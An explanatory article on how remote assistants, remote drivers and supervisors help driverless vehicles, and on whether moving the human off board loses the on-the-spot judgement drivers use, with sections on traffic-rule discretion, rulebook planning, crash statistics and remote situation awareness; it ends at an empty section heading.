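# Remote human supervision of driverless vehicles and the loss of on-site discretionary judgement

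## Who supervises a driverless vehicle, and from where

Remote supervisors assist driverless vehicles from elsewhere, usually a control room, and see the road through the vehicles' cameras and other sensors. Companies use remote supervision for robotaxis, trucks and shuttle buses. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 vehicles and roughly 70 people on duty worldwide to assist them, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

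Besides steering and braking, a driver in the vehicle constantly makes small judgements that traffic rules leave open, such as whether to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down van. When nobody on board can make that judgement, software or a remote person makes it, or the vehicle waits behind the van. How much a remote person can contribute depends on their role, and engineers, companies and regulators still disagree about what the roles are.

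### How the vehicle drives and why it stops

The hardware and software that drive the vehicle make up its automated driving system (ADS). *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) splits the ADS's work into three stages. In the Sense stage, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed software that locates the vehicle, detects the objects around it and predicts where they will move. In the Plan stage, the software selects a manoeuvre such as waiting or overtaking, finds a collision-free path for it and sets the speed along that path. In the Act stage, a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers call these three stages together the dynamic driving task, which does not include choosing a destination.

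An ADS can get stuck at more than one of these stages. Sometimes the software detects something it cannot classify, or mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. In other cases it classifies everything correctly but finds no valid path, because a stopped vehicle blocks the lane and the way round it crosses a line that the software treats as a barrier.

Most of the field borrows its vocabulary from SAE International, an association of engineers, particularly its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions that an automated driving system (ADS) is designed to handle, including weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at any hour, in any weather short of heavy snow.

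SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 system may hand a problem to a human who is ready to take over, but a Level 4 system, the kind in today's robotaxis, must handle a serious fault or an exit from its operating domain without relying on a human to do so. It does this by reaching a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling over to the kerb is the usual example.

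Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a vehicle that has stopped to minimise risk may still be more dangerous than society accepts. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following vehicle's reaction time, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions. Stopping to wait for a human therefore carries its own risk, and a remote supervisor who hesitates is not always choosing the safe option.

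### Names for the people at a distance

SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant human gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when its automated driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage", so that the vehicle can continue its trip. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task, which includes steering and braking, in real time.

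SAE (2021) illustrated the difference with a passing manoeuvre. The vehicle counts as Level 3 if a remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, and as Level 4 if that person sends instructions that the ADS carries out. A company that wants to advertise Level 4 therefore has a reason to call its remote staff "assistants". Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, would put the remotely driven vehicle at Level 1 or 2.

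The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of technology companies that works under SAE, has a longer list of jobs. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". The consortium divides remote work into dealings with vehicles or fleets and dealings with people, according to a proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a companion text to United Nations vehicle rules. It distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, remote monitoring, dispatching and customer support, even when one employee both assists and dispatches, according to AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks and helped create the definitions, told US senator Edward Markey that its specialists advise a truck much as a dispatcher advises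 a human driver.

Dispatching is part of fleet management. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) proposes a control room in which a fleet manager plans routes, keeps vehicles charged and on schedule, reads error messages and takes emergency calls. A remote operator handles driving problems, one vehicle at a time. Passenger support is a separate job, which Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC) calls remote user assistance. An operator gives information or advice on request to passengers or nearby road users.

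Remote monitoring is the most loosely defined of these terms. NTC uses it for oversight of a vehicle's condition, occupants and cargo. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, use it for a person watching the driving in real time with no power to take over. Shi and colleagues argue that monitoring is always part of assisting or driving, never a separate job, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and how to react.

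Definitions differ in other ways too. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts advice to passengers and other road users as remote assistance, while AVSC treats it as different work. Pressing an emergency stop button fits neither of SAE's definitions well, because it is more than advice but less than driving. Wolf and colleagues call this remote intervention, and they include releasing a stopped vehicle, switching off the ADS and sounding the horn in the same category. United Nations drafters could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and UNECE then received a proposal to explain that the two terms meant the same thing.

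The definitions are hardest to apply to an ordinary case, in which a vehicle stops short of an object and a remote person tells the ADS that it is a plastic bag. Recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and a Level 4 ADS must perform the whole of that task. Bogdoll and colleagues noted that, on a strict reading, an assistant could never supply such a classification, although classifying objects is a standard example of remote assistance. They still placed the practice under Levels 4 and 5, but called its status unclear.

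Shi and colleagues offer a way out. They ask where in the vehicle's software the human input goes. If it enters at Sense or Plan, the person assists; if it goes straight to Act, the person drives. The equipment in the control room settles nothing. A person could turn a steering wheel to show that the vehicle should go round an object, and if the software reads the movement only as information about the object, that is still assistance. (By the same test the "technical supervisor" of German law is a remote assistant.)

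This test has the advantage that an engineer can apply it by inspecting the software, but it tracks who moves the vehicle. A person who draws a path over the solid line and round the van counts as an assistant because the ADS steers, even though that person has made the judgement a driver would have made.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a typical case. A car approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot determine which lane they close. The software sends a request to an available human agent trained to handle that type of request. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, then answers which lane is closed. In other cases the agent may direct the car to a particular lane or, in the most complex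 ones, propose a path.

Getting an answer from a remote agent takes seconds on average, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving in the meantime. It resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent replies. When an answer arrives, the ADS checks it against the surroundings, which may have changed. Waymo cites a car that did not take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, and the agent proposed that it merge back onto the road. The ADS can also stop despite the advice, and if the car remains stuck, a roadside crew retrieves it. By then the agent has returned to a pool and may be looking at another car. If no answer comes, an Aurora truck would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

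These are the companies' own accounts. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned declined to disclose how often their staff step in. The check on human answers can also fail, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant supplied wrong information.

Unlike the question about the cones, which is a request for information, some requests are closer to asking permission. In AVSC's worked example, as AutoVision News relates it, construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The software can detect and follow the lines, but it sends a request because the rules ordinarily forbid the manoeuvre. The assistant looks at the images and confirms that the vehicle may go ahead. The situation is like that of the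 broken-down van. The assistant exercises discretion in the full sense, but only for a moment and only on the point in the request.

Hans and Walter describe a slower procedure, in which the ADS must first stop the vehicle before an assistant can guide it, disrupting the traffic behind. Probably both happen, with the control room handling quick questions while the car is moving and harder ones after it has stopped. After a stop, according to Wolf and colleagues, the remote operator looks for the cause and, if it has gone, lets the vehicle continue on its planned path. If something still blocks the road, the operator enters a different manoeuvre and watches the vehicle perform it. If that fails, the operator can switch the ADS off and send someone to the scene.

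### A driver at a distance and a driver on board

A remote driver typically sits at a steering wheel and pedals in front of slightly delayed camera images. The driver watches the road continuously and drives until the ADS can resume. Hans and Walter argue that a remote driver can take over a moving vehicle and drive it through several miles of missing lane markings, whereas an assistant could only resolve one local problem at a time. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, but the argument follows from the definitions of the two roles.

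Remote driving is vulnerable to a poor connection. Brettin and colleagues imagine a remote operator guiding a vehicle through a construction site that lies outside the operational design domain of its automated driving system (ADS). If the connection degrades halfway through, the operator cannot control the vehicle properly, and the ADS may be unable to stop it properly either. Companies in the United States mostly avoid this problem by not driving vehicles remotely, although Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort at up to 10 miles per hour.

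A safety driver sits in the vehicle during tests and trials. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*, a British study of how to move this job out of the vehicle, describes the work as continually monitoring the vehicle's surroundings and displays. The safety driver has the controls within reach and can act without a request from the software.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives the clearest account of what changes when this person leaves the vehicle. His paper *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes six roles that a person can fill on site or remotely: operator, supervisor, decider, incident responder, standby and maintainer. The supervisor and the decider matter most for the loss of on-site judgement. A supervisor has to notice trouble unprompted and intervene. A decider answers questions from the system, such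 as whether a traffic light is red or green, and has no duty to watch in between. If the question is "what do I do now?", Koopman counts the work as incident response, which calls for open-ended problem-solving.

A safety driver supervises the vehicle. Waymo says its remote assistants do not monitor vehicles and only respond to requests, so they are deciders rather than supervisors. A service that replaces safety drivers with such assistants moves the human out of the vehicle and also relies on software to detect when a human is needed.

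Whether a decider does safety work is disputed. AVSC holds that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT", the dynamic driving task. Koopman called the consortium's document useful and timely when it appeared in 2023, but he now rejects the conclusion that companies draw from that sentence. He argues that a person whose answer changes what the vehicle does owes a duty of care, and that there was no reason to ask if the answer changes nothing. Waymo replies in effect that its cars send requests even when the ADS could confidently proceed, and that the ADS can reject any answer.

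That reply is good for some answers and weak for others. An ADS can reject a path because a cyclist is in it, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about a traffic light whose colour it could not determine. Shi and colleagues, who accept the term "assistance", concede that an assistant who declares an area drivable may cause the ADS to disregard an object it had detected there. They would require continuous human monitoring whenever this takes the vehicle outside its domain. AVSC has also moved towards taking the assistant's performance seriously, with guidance on training, assessment and human factors (AVSC, 2026).

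The jobs compare as follows, though one person may hold several of them in a small fleet.

| Role | What the person sees | Watches continuously? | What the person can command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-board safety driver | The street itself and the vehicle's displays | Yes | Steering, brakes and accelerator |
| Remote driver | Camera images, with a delay | Yes, while driving | Steering, brakes and accelerator, sometimes within software limits |
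| Remote supervisor | Live images and data from the vehicle | Yes | A stop, or a takeover where remote controls exist |
| Remote assistant (a decider) | Live and recent video, and what the software has detected | No; from the request to the answer, sometimes until the manoeuvre ends | An answer, a permission or a proposed path, which the ADS can reject |
| Fleet manager | Positions, schedules and error messages for many vehicles | Yes, but the fleet and not the road | Routes and staff; in some designs also a stop |
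| Passenger support agent | Mainly what passengers report | No | Nothing about the driving |
| Field operator | The vehicle and the street, after travelling there | No | Manual driving or removal of the vehicle |

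## What discretion a driver on the road uses, and what it is worth

Drivers use discretion where a rule is vague, where two rules conflict, or where following a rule would be pointless or harmful. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) sorts the rules of the road into four layers: what physics permits, what the law says drivers must do, what official guidance says they should do, and what drivers tend to do. The layers leave gaps and sometimes contradict one another. Drivers resolve most of these problems on the spot with common sense, and the police and courts deal with the rest.

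### Four kinds of discretion

Drivers most often use discretion to interpret a vague rule. Many country roads in Britain have no speed-limit signs. A default maximum applies, but under the Highway Code, the official guide to traffic rules, drivers should also slow down for the road, the weather and the people around them. Someone who drives at the speed limit in heavy rain can still commit the offence of careless driving, because the legal test is what a competent and careful driver would have done.

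*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) explains why the law for drivers is hard to put into software. Law for manufacturers, such as the European directive on brakes, is precise, and engineers can translate it into code fairly easily. Law for drivers uses phrases like "reasonable care" to cover situations nobody foresaw, and applying it takes knowledge of the social world as well as the physical one. The manufacturer had to supply working brakes, and the driver had to decide when to use them. Without a driver, somebody has to turn the law for drivers into instructions for a machine.

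Engineers usually put vague road rules into software by choosing a number. German law, for example, requires a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle ahead. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), researchers who formalised this rule drew on court decisions and on a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) treats the Highway Code similarly, multiplying a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. Because only the largest factor counts, the formula requires no more room for fog on an icy road than for the worse of the two alone, though a careful driver would probably leave more.

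In a justified breach, by contrast, the rule is clear and the driver breaks it for a good reason, for example by mounting the pavement to let an ambulance through. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, set out the British law on this. Driving on a footpath is an offence, with a defence for someone who did it to save life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency". The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviewed the law for automated vehicles, found very little case law on what the defence covers. The Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb, even for an emergency vehicle.

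Software can learn the lawful part of this behaviour. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, includes a question about an approaching ambulance in which the model must infer the duty to pull over from the siren and flashing lights. The right answer follows from a traffic law, but no such law covers what to do when the only place to pull over is the pavement.

Drivers also commit small breaches out of habit, often without thinking of them as decisions. A driver who does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone because everyone else does has broken the law, and good intentions are no defence. This rarely has consequences, since the police seldom see it and often let it pass. An automated vehicle records its speed continuously, so, as Reed and colleagues point out, every breach becomes identifiable. The developer also has to program in any tolerance for speeding, which means a company that does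 so across thousands of cars has planned its offences. According to Manas and colleagues, McLachlan and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 5% over the limit to match real enforcement.

Leniency towards other people usually breaks no rule. A driver with the right of way lets someone out of a side road, or waits for a pedestrian who is crossing in the wrong place. Bus drivers do the same for passengers when they wait for someone running to the stop. Yielding is easy to program, but deciding when to stop yielding is harder. Manas and colleagues warn that aggressive drivers may exploit a vehicle that follows the rules strictly. They also imagine one that waits indefinitely at a four-way stop because human drivers expect some assertiveness and it never edges forward. Edging forward too early can be an offence, so an exchange between two drivers often involves leniency from one and a small breach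 by the other.

### A van beside a solid line

Suppose a van has stopped on a street with one lane in each direction, next to a solid white centre line. Whether a driver may pass it depends on the country. Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. In Britain, then, the driver has to interpret the words "necessary" and "clear". Where the law has no such exception, passing the van is a breach, and the driver has to decide whether it is a justified one. The driver looks for much the same things in both cases:

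- **The van.** Hazard lights, a raised bonnet or a warning triangle suggest a breakdown. Brake lights alone suggest the end of a queue, and an open side door suggests a delivery that will take a minute.
- **People near it.** The van's driver may be waving traffic past. Feet visible under the van, or a child on the pavement, mean that somebody could step out from in front of it.
- **The reason for the line.** Road authorities usually paint a solid line because of a bend, a crest or a junction, and the driver may know or guess which.
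- **The oncoming lane.** The driver leans over, or eases the car sideways, to see further past the van. Engine noise or headlights on a wet road can give away a vehicle that is still out of sight.
- **Other drivers.** Cars ahead may already have gone round. An oncoming driver may slow down and flash their lights, or a motorcyclist behind may have started to overtake.
- **Time.** It matters how long the van has been there, how long the queue is, and whether there is a siren somewhere in it.

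Suppose a driver going round a stopped van has to travel 40 metres on the wrong side of the line at 20 km/h. This takes about seven seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 100 metres, so the driver needs about 140 metres of clear road before pulling out. If a bend cuts the view to 80 metres, the driver can wait, creep out to see more, or rely on someone else, such as an oncoming driver who has stopped to let them through. A wave from the van's driver is little help if that person cannot see round the bend either.

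The driver can also change their mind. If they have pulled halfway out and see a cyclist, they can brake and pull back in without explaining it to anyone.

On most days this judgement saves the people in the queue a few minutes, at some risk of a head-on collision. It is worth much more if an ambulance is in the queue.

### Whether automated vehicles should break rules

Reed and colleagues argue that automated vehicles should sometimes break traffic rules, because strict compliance does not always minimise harm. They examined two breaches, speeding and mounting the kerb, drawing on a Law Commission consultation with 178 respondents. Most respondents thought that avoiding a collision could justify mounting the kerb as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed for an emergency vehicle, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Support fell as the reason moved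 from safety to convenience, which weakens the case for passing the van, since the usual reason for doing so is convenience.

On speeding, some respondents would let a vehicle exceed the limit to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrived, or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. One suggested allowing this for at most 5 or 10 seconds. Opponents replied that a vehicle should never begin a manoeuvre that might require speeding, and that any tolerance would become the new limit. They also argued that today's tolerances exist because of inaccurate speedometers and human inattention, neither of which excuses speeding by software. The argument against beginning such a manoeuvre works well for overtaking, but less well for mounting the kerb to let an ambulance pass, because the ambulance arrives whatever the automated vehicle did earlier.

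The broader case for fixed rules is that they make a vehicle predictable to other people. Someone who steps into the road because automated vehicles always stop at red lights has a legitimate complaint if one does not. But following the rules does not guarantee predictability. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goodall that found other vehicles hit automated vehicles from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Goodall thought the way automated vehicles stopped, or stayed stopped, at junctions probably contributed.

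Reed and colleagues propose an "ethical goal function" to settle when a breach is acceptable. Government would set this formula after public consultation, and it would score a vehicle's options by things like the risk of harm. The vehicle would use it to work out the best option, including whether to exceed the limit or mount the kerb. Each country could have its own formula and revise it. They reject letting passengers choose the vehicle's ethics with a dial, since a selfish setting might lead the vehicle to kill a pedestrian. They concede that nobody had supplied an ethical goal function. Their own respondents could not agree about two fairly simple breaches, so agreement on a general formula seems unlikely.

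They also argued that software trained on examples cannot justify its actions. That argument is weaker now that Manas and colleagues have described a system in which a language model looks up the local traffic law, advises the vehicle and explains the decision in a sentence. However, such a model can still misread an exception or invent a rule.

Another proposal is to write the missing rules down. In 2019 researchers writing with a self-driving company called for a "Digital Highway Code", a complete, public and machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions. As Tennant and colleagues describe it, the code would specify when a vehicle may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, mount the pavement or pass a defective traffic light. It could also make vague courtesies enforceable, for instance by setting a minimum distance for passing other road users. An engineer they interviewed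 complained that courts work out too much of the law after a crash: "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!"

Tennant and colleagues worry that such a code would make flexible rules rigid and impose one standard on very different places. They compare driving to other work that depends on improvisation. Employees sometimes protest by "working to rule", following their contracts to the letter, which shows how much of the job no contract covers. The engineer also hoped that the law would eventually follow the software's rules, and pedestrians and cyclists would then be subject to them too. These concerns support public debate about the code, which Tennant and colleagues ask for, more than they support having no code. Companies will program some response to the van anyway, and people can at least object to the rule if it is public.

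### What crash figures measure

Crash figures are the strongest evidence that cars can be safe without a driver on board. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

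Companies must report minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. To compare automated vehicles with human drivers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, so the comparison probably favours them. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, so Goodall's earlier finding does not hold for this fleet. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can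 calculate their rates.

These safety figures do not measure discretion. A robotaxi that waits 20 minutes behind a van has a perfect safety record for those 20 minutes, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it. The figures also leave out violations that hurt nobody, such as a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus. They cover the whole service, including remote assistants, so they cannot show how much of the improvement comes from following the rules, from better sensors and from human help.

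The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. The figures are a good reason to prefer Waymo's cars to the average driver, but they do not show that a sober, attentive professional in the same car would have added nothing.

### How people judge a machine that breaks a rule

Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, tested how the public reacts to discretionary actions, their term for manoeuvres that a driver chooses after evaluating the situation, for safety or to improve traffic flow. In three online experiments, UK residents read nine short illustrated stories about a vehicle. In one story, which is close to the van example, a tow truck stops in the lane and switches on its hazard lights, blocking the traffic behind.

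Participants read stories in which the driver had an impeccable safety record. Some were told that the driver was a fully automated system, and others that it was a human professional. In the first two experiments, the vehicle crossed the centre line, and each participant's stories ended either in collisions with minor injuries or in near misses. In the third, the vehicle stayed in its lane, and the endings ranged from a traffic jam or a collision to a good result. Participants rated their blame and trust from 0 to 10 after each story. The effect size η² in the table is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for.

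| What the vehicle did | Participants | Effect of who drove on blame | Effect of the outcome on blame | Mean trust, human and automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed a broken line | 129 | Not significant overall (p = 0.052) | η² = 0.21 | 7.29 and 5.17 |
| Crossed double solid lines | 152 | More blame for the automated system, η² = 0.03 | η² = 0.34 | 6.17 and 3.94 |
| Stayed in its lane | 171 | More blame for the automated system, η² = 0.04 | η² = 0.30 | 7.40 and 5.60 |

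People blamed the machine slightly more than the human driver for crossing solid lines, with averages of 4.54 and 3.86. When the vehicle crossed a broken line, they blamed the machine more only in emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road (η² = 0.04 for the interaction). In slower situations, such as the one with the tow truck, the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people judge a lawful manoeuvre by how well the driver performs it and an unlawful one by whether the driver should have attempted it.

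Blame depended far more on the outcome than on who was driving. In the experiment with solid lines, blame averaged 5.49 after a collision and 2.90 after a near miss, even though factors outside the vehicle's control, such as a car backing out of a driveway, determined which happened. People also blamed the automated system more than the human driver for staying in the lane, so a company cannot avoid blame simply by programming its cars to wait. Participants became less willing to use automated vehicles after stories in which waiting ended badly, just as they did after stories in which unlawful manoeuvres ended in collisions.

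The gap in trust is larger, but it is weaker evidence about discretion, since trust in the automated system closely followed what participants had thought of such vehicles beforehand. The stories were also hypothetical, and the bad endings in the third experiment were often milder, which makes it hard to compare acting with waiting. Zhang and colleagues treat crossing double solid lines as always illegal in Britain, which overlooks the exception for stationary vehicles. No remote person approved the manoeuvre in any of the stories, so the results cannot show whether people would blame that person instead.

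### Where the judgement goes

Without a driver on board, programmers can decide in advance how the van should behave. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the best-known method, the rulebook, at the self-driving company nuTonomy (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule *r* gives every possible path *x* a score *r*(*x*), which is zero if the path complies fully and rises with the severity of the breach. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. The rulebook also ranks the rules. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranking rule that *x* breaks less badly. When the ranking is complete, this works like alphabetical order, with the software comparing the paths on the top rule and moving to the next rule only to break a tie.

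One of their examples fits the van almost exactly. It has four paths and four rules, and 1 marks a breach.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| Cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

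Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest and the preference for a short path ranks lowest. The software squeezes past the van if keeping to the lane outranks keeping clear of obstacles, and crosses the line by the shorter path if that order is reversed. Censi and colleagues also allow a rulebook to leave these two rules unranked, in which case whoever builds the planning software makes the choice. If the programmers instead rank the lane rule highest and the lane is too narrow to squeeze past the van, the vehicle waits until the van moves.

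Ranking the rules makes the software's decision explicit and open to inspection, unlike a driver's. But a strict ranking can't take into account how long the delay is. A driver might wait one minute behind a stopped van before crossing the line to pass it, but not twenty. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above avoiding delay, the software will wait however long it takes, and if it ranks below, the software will cross to avoid even a short delay. Programmers can soften this with a threshold, such as treating the van as an obstacle only after it has stood still for 30 seconds. Much of the judgement then lies in setting the threshold and in telling a broken-down van from the last vehicle in a queue.

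A ranking can also serve the company's interests. In another illustration, Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions for which the vehicle would be at fault priority over avoiding collisions that someone else causes. The vehicle then hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than cross the line and hit an oncoming vehicle. They suggest that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set such priorities.

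Later work has made rulebooks more practical, but they still depend on somebody's judgement. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts rules into groups of equal rank and orders the groups so that any two rules can be compared. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) has 25 rules and ranks avoiding other vehicles above obeying traffic lights and staying on the drivable surface. Its rule on lane selection, in the lowest group, is a placeholder that no path can break. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), different driving situations need different rankings, and its own are only baselines. Its algorithm swaps priorities until the ranking best matches the preferences of people who have compared sample paths. Those people judge the sample paths, not the street in front of the vehicle.

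Programmers can also write exceptions to rules. Manas and colleagues describe a framework with the base rule "do not cross a solid line" and an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The system can record that the exception justified the manoeuvre, which would help an investigator. But somebody still has to define "caution", which is as vague as anything in the Highway Code.

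A remote person could supply the caution. Some respondents to the Law Commission similarly suggested that a human in charge of the vehicle could take over when it needed to leave the road to let an ambulance pass or to free the traffic. That person could weigh the benefits and risks, and would be responsible for breaking the rules. Reed and colleagues objected that the vehicle must first detect, promptly and accurately, that it needs a human, and must then hand over safely. The same difficulty remains when the human is in a control room.

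If neither the software nor a remote person resolves the situation, the vehicle stops. Zhang and colleagues mention a case in Phoenix in 2023, when a police officer directed a Waymo car to take another route because a parade was approaching. The car did not follow the directions, traffic came to a halt, and neither the officer nor the passengers knew what to do. When a robotaxi waits behind the van, the drivers behind it have to decide instead whether to cross the line, and they now have two vehicles to pass.

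### The claim of loss

The claim that remote supervision loses something valuable rests on six partly independent premises. A single failure can be enough to cause that loss. For example, a remote supervisor who sees everything but has no authority to approve the manoeuvre helps the queue no more than one who sees nothing. The claim also assumes that the driver on board would have judged well, which the crash figures give some reason to doubt.

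1. **The remote person perceives less.** Cameras may not convey the engine noise, the wave or the view gained by leaning over. The premise matters only if the missing cues would have changed the decision, and it is weaker if the vehicle's sensors show things that a driver would have missed.
2. **The remote person is involved only on request.** A driver notices unprompted that the van is not going to move. The premise fails if somebody watches continuously, or if the software reliably asks whenever a good driver would have hesitated.
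3. **The remote person chooses among set answers.** The software may ask whether the lane is blocked when the useful question is whether to wait for the ambulance to pass first. The loss is small if the person can reject the question or propose something else.
4. **The remote person has less time.** By the time they have understood the scene, the gap in the oncoming traffic may have closed. This counts for less with a broken-down van, which will probably still be there in a minute, than with an ambulance.
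5. **The remote person may lack authority.** Law or company policy may forbid them to approve a manoeuvre that a driver could have chosen and defended in court afterwards.
6. **The remote person bears less responsibility.** They run no risk of injury, and their employer may answer for the mistake. This could make them careless. It could also make them too cautious, if the company punishes a bad approval but never a long wait.

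## What a remote operator can and cannot perceive

How much a remote operator needs to perceive depends on the judgement they are making. A clear picture is enough to confirm that a broken-down van has its hazard lights on. Telling whether the van's driver is about to step into the road takes a better view and some understanding of people. Choosing when to pull out also requires an up-to-date sense of how fast everything is moving.

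### Three levels of situation awareness

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. The most widely cited model, which Mica Endsley published in 1988, divides it into three levels. Perception means noticing the van, the solid line and a cyclist in the mirror. Comprehension means realising that the van has broken down and that the cyclist is catching up. Projection means expecting the cyclist to swing out round the van in a few seconds. People can fail at comprehension or projection even with a perfect picture, so better cameras do not guarantee better judgement.

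Endsley developed the model with military pilots, who sit in the aircraft they fly. Mutzenich's thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), asks how well it fits operators who are not in the vehicle. A 2021 review included in the thesis, which Mutzenich wrote with three colleagues, keeps the model's three levels but identifies two problems. Endsley defined situation awareness as an internal model of the world around a person, but the world around a remote operator is a control room. Endsley also described it as something people accumulate over a whole mission, whereas a remote operator joins a scene partway through.

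The review lists four difficulties for remote operators. They start "out of the loop", with no recent knowledge of the vehicle. They see the scene after a delay. They lack embodiment, the sense of being part of the vehicle that makes drivers duck as they pass under a low bridge. Their workload can also be too heavy or too light, since too many screens overwhelm people and too few requests dull their attention. When the review appeared, much of the evidence came from robots, ships and drivers taking over from automation in their own cars. The review identified the risks well, but this evidence could not show how large they were for remotely supervised cars.

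Researchers have since measured some of them, mostly in remote driving. Their findings about what a camera shows also apply to remote assistants, who look at similar screens, but findings about steering with a delay mostly don't, because assistants leave the steering to the automated driving system (ADS).

### What people take from a video

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested what people notice in videos of roads. Ten British licence-holders watched eight silent videos filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. When each video stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what would happen next.

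The road itself made up 30% of what participants mentioned about the present scene, and the driver's own position, speed and decisions made up another 21%. Participants also inferred things that a camera doesn't record directly, such as that a vehicle had parked to deliver a package, that a driver was slowing down to look for an address, or that a gap was too narrow for two cars. Silent video therefore supports much of the reasoning needed to deal with a stopped van. Participants often made predictions while describing the present, which led Mutzenich and colleagues to conclude that people develop comprehension and prediction together rather than one after the other.

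Some participants also reported things that were not in the videos. One said that another car had flashed its headlights, and one remembered a second roundabout. A third described indicating before going round a vehicle, which the video could not have shown. People seem to fill gaps with what usually happens. The imagined flash is the most worrying error, since drivers often take a flash as permission to go. But people sitting in a car misremember things too, and the study had no in-car group for comparison.

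In a later experiment in the thesis, Mutzenich found that adding a rear-view feed to the forward view made situation awareness worse. In another, people watching 360-degree video made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with a screen. A likely reason is that viewers have to divide their attention between the forward and rear-view feeds, while a headset shows them one picture that follows the head.

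A remote operator can also lose track of which way a movable camera is pointing, whereas a driver who looks sideways can feel which way their head is turned. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera to look at something, forgot to turn it back and drove the robot into the crowd.

### Views, distances and missing senses

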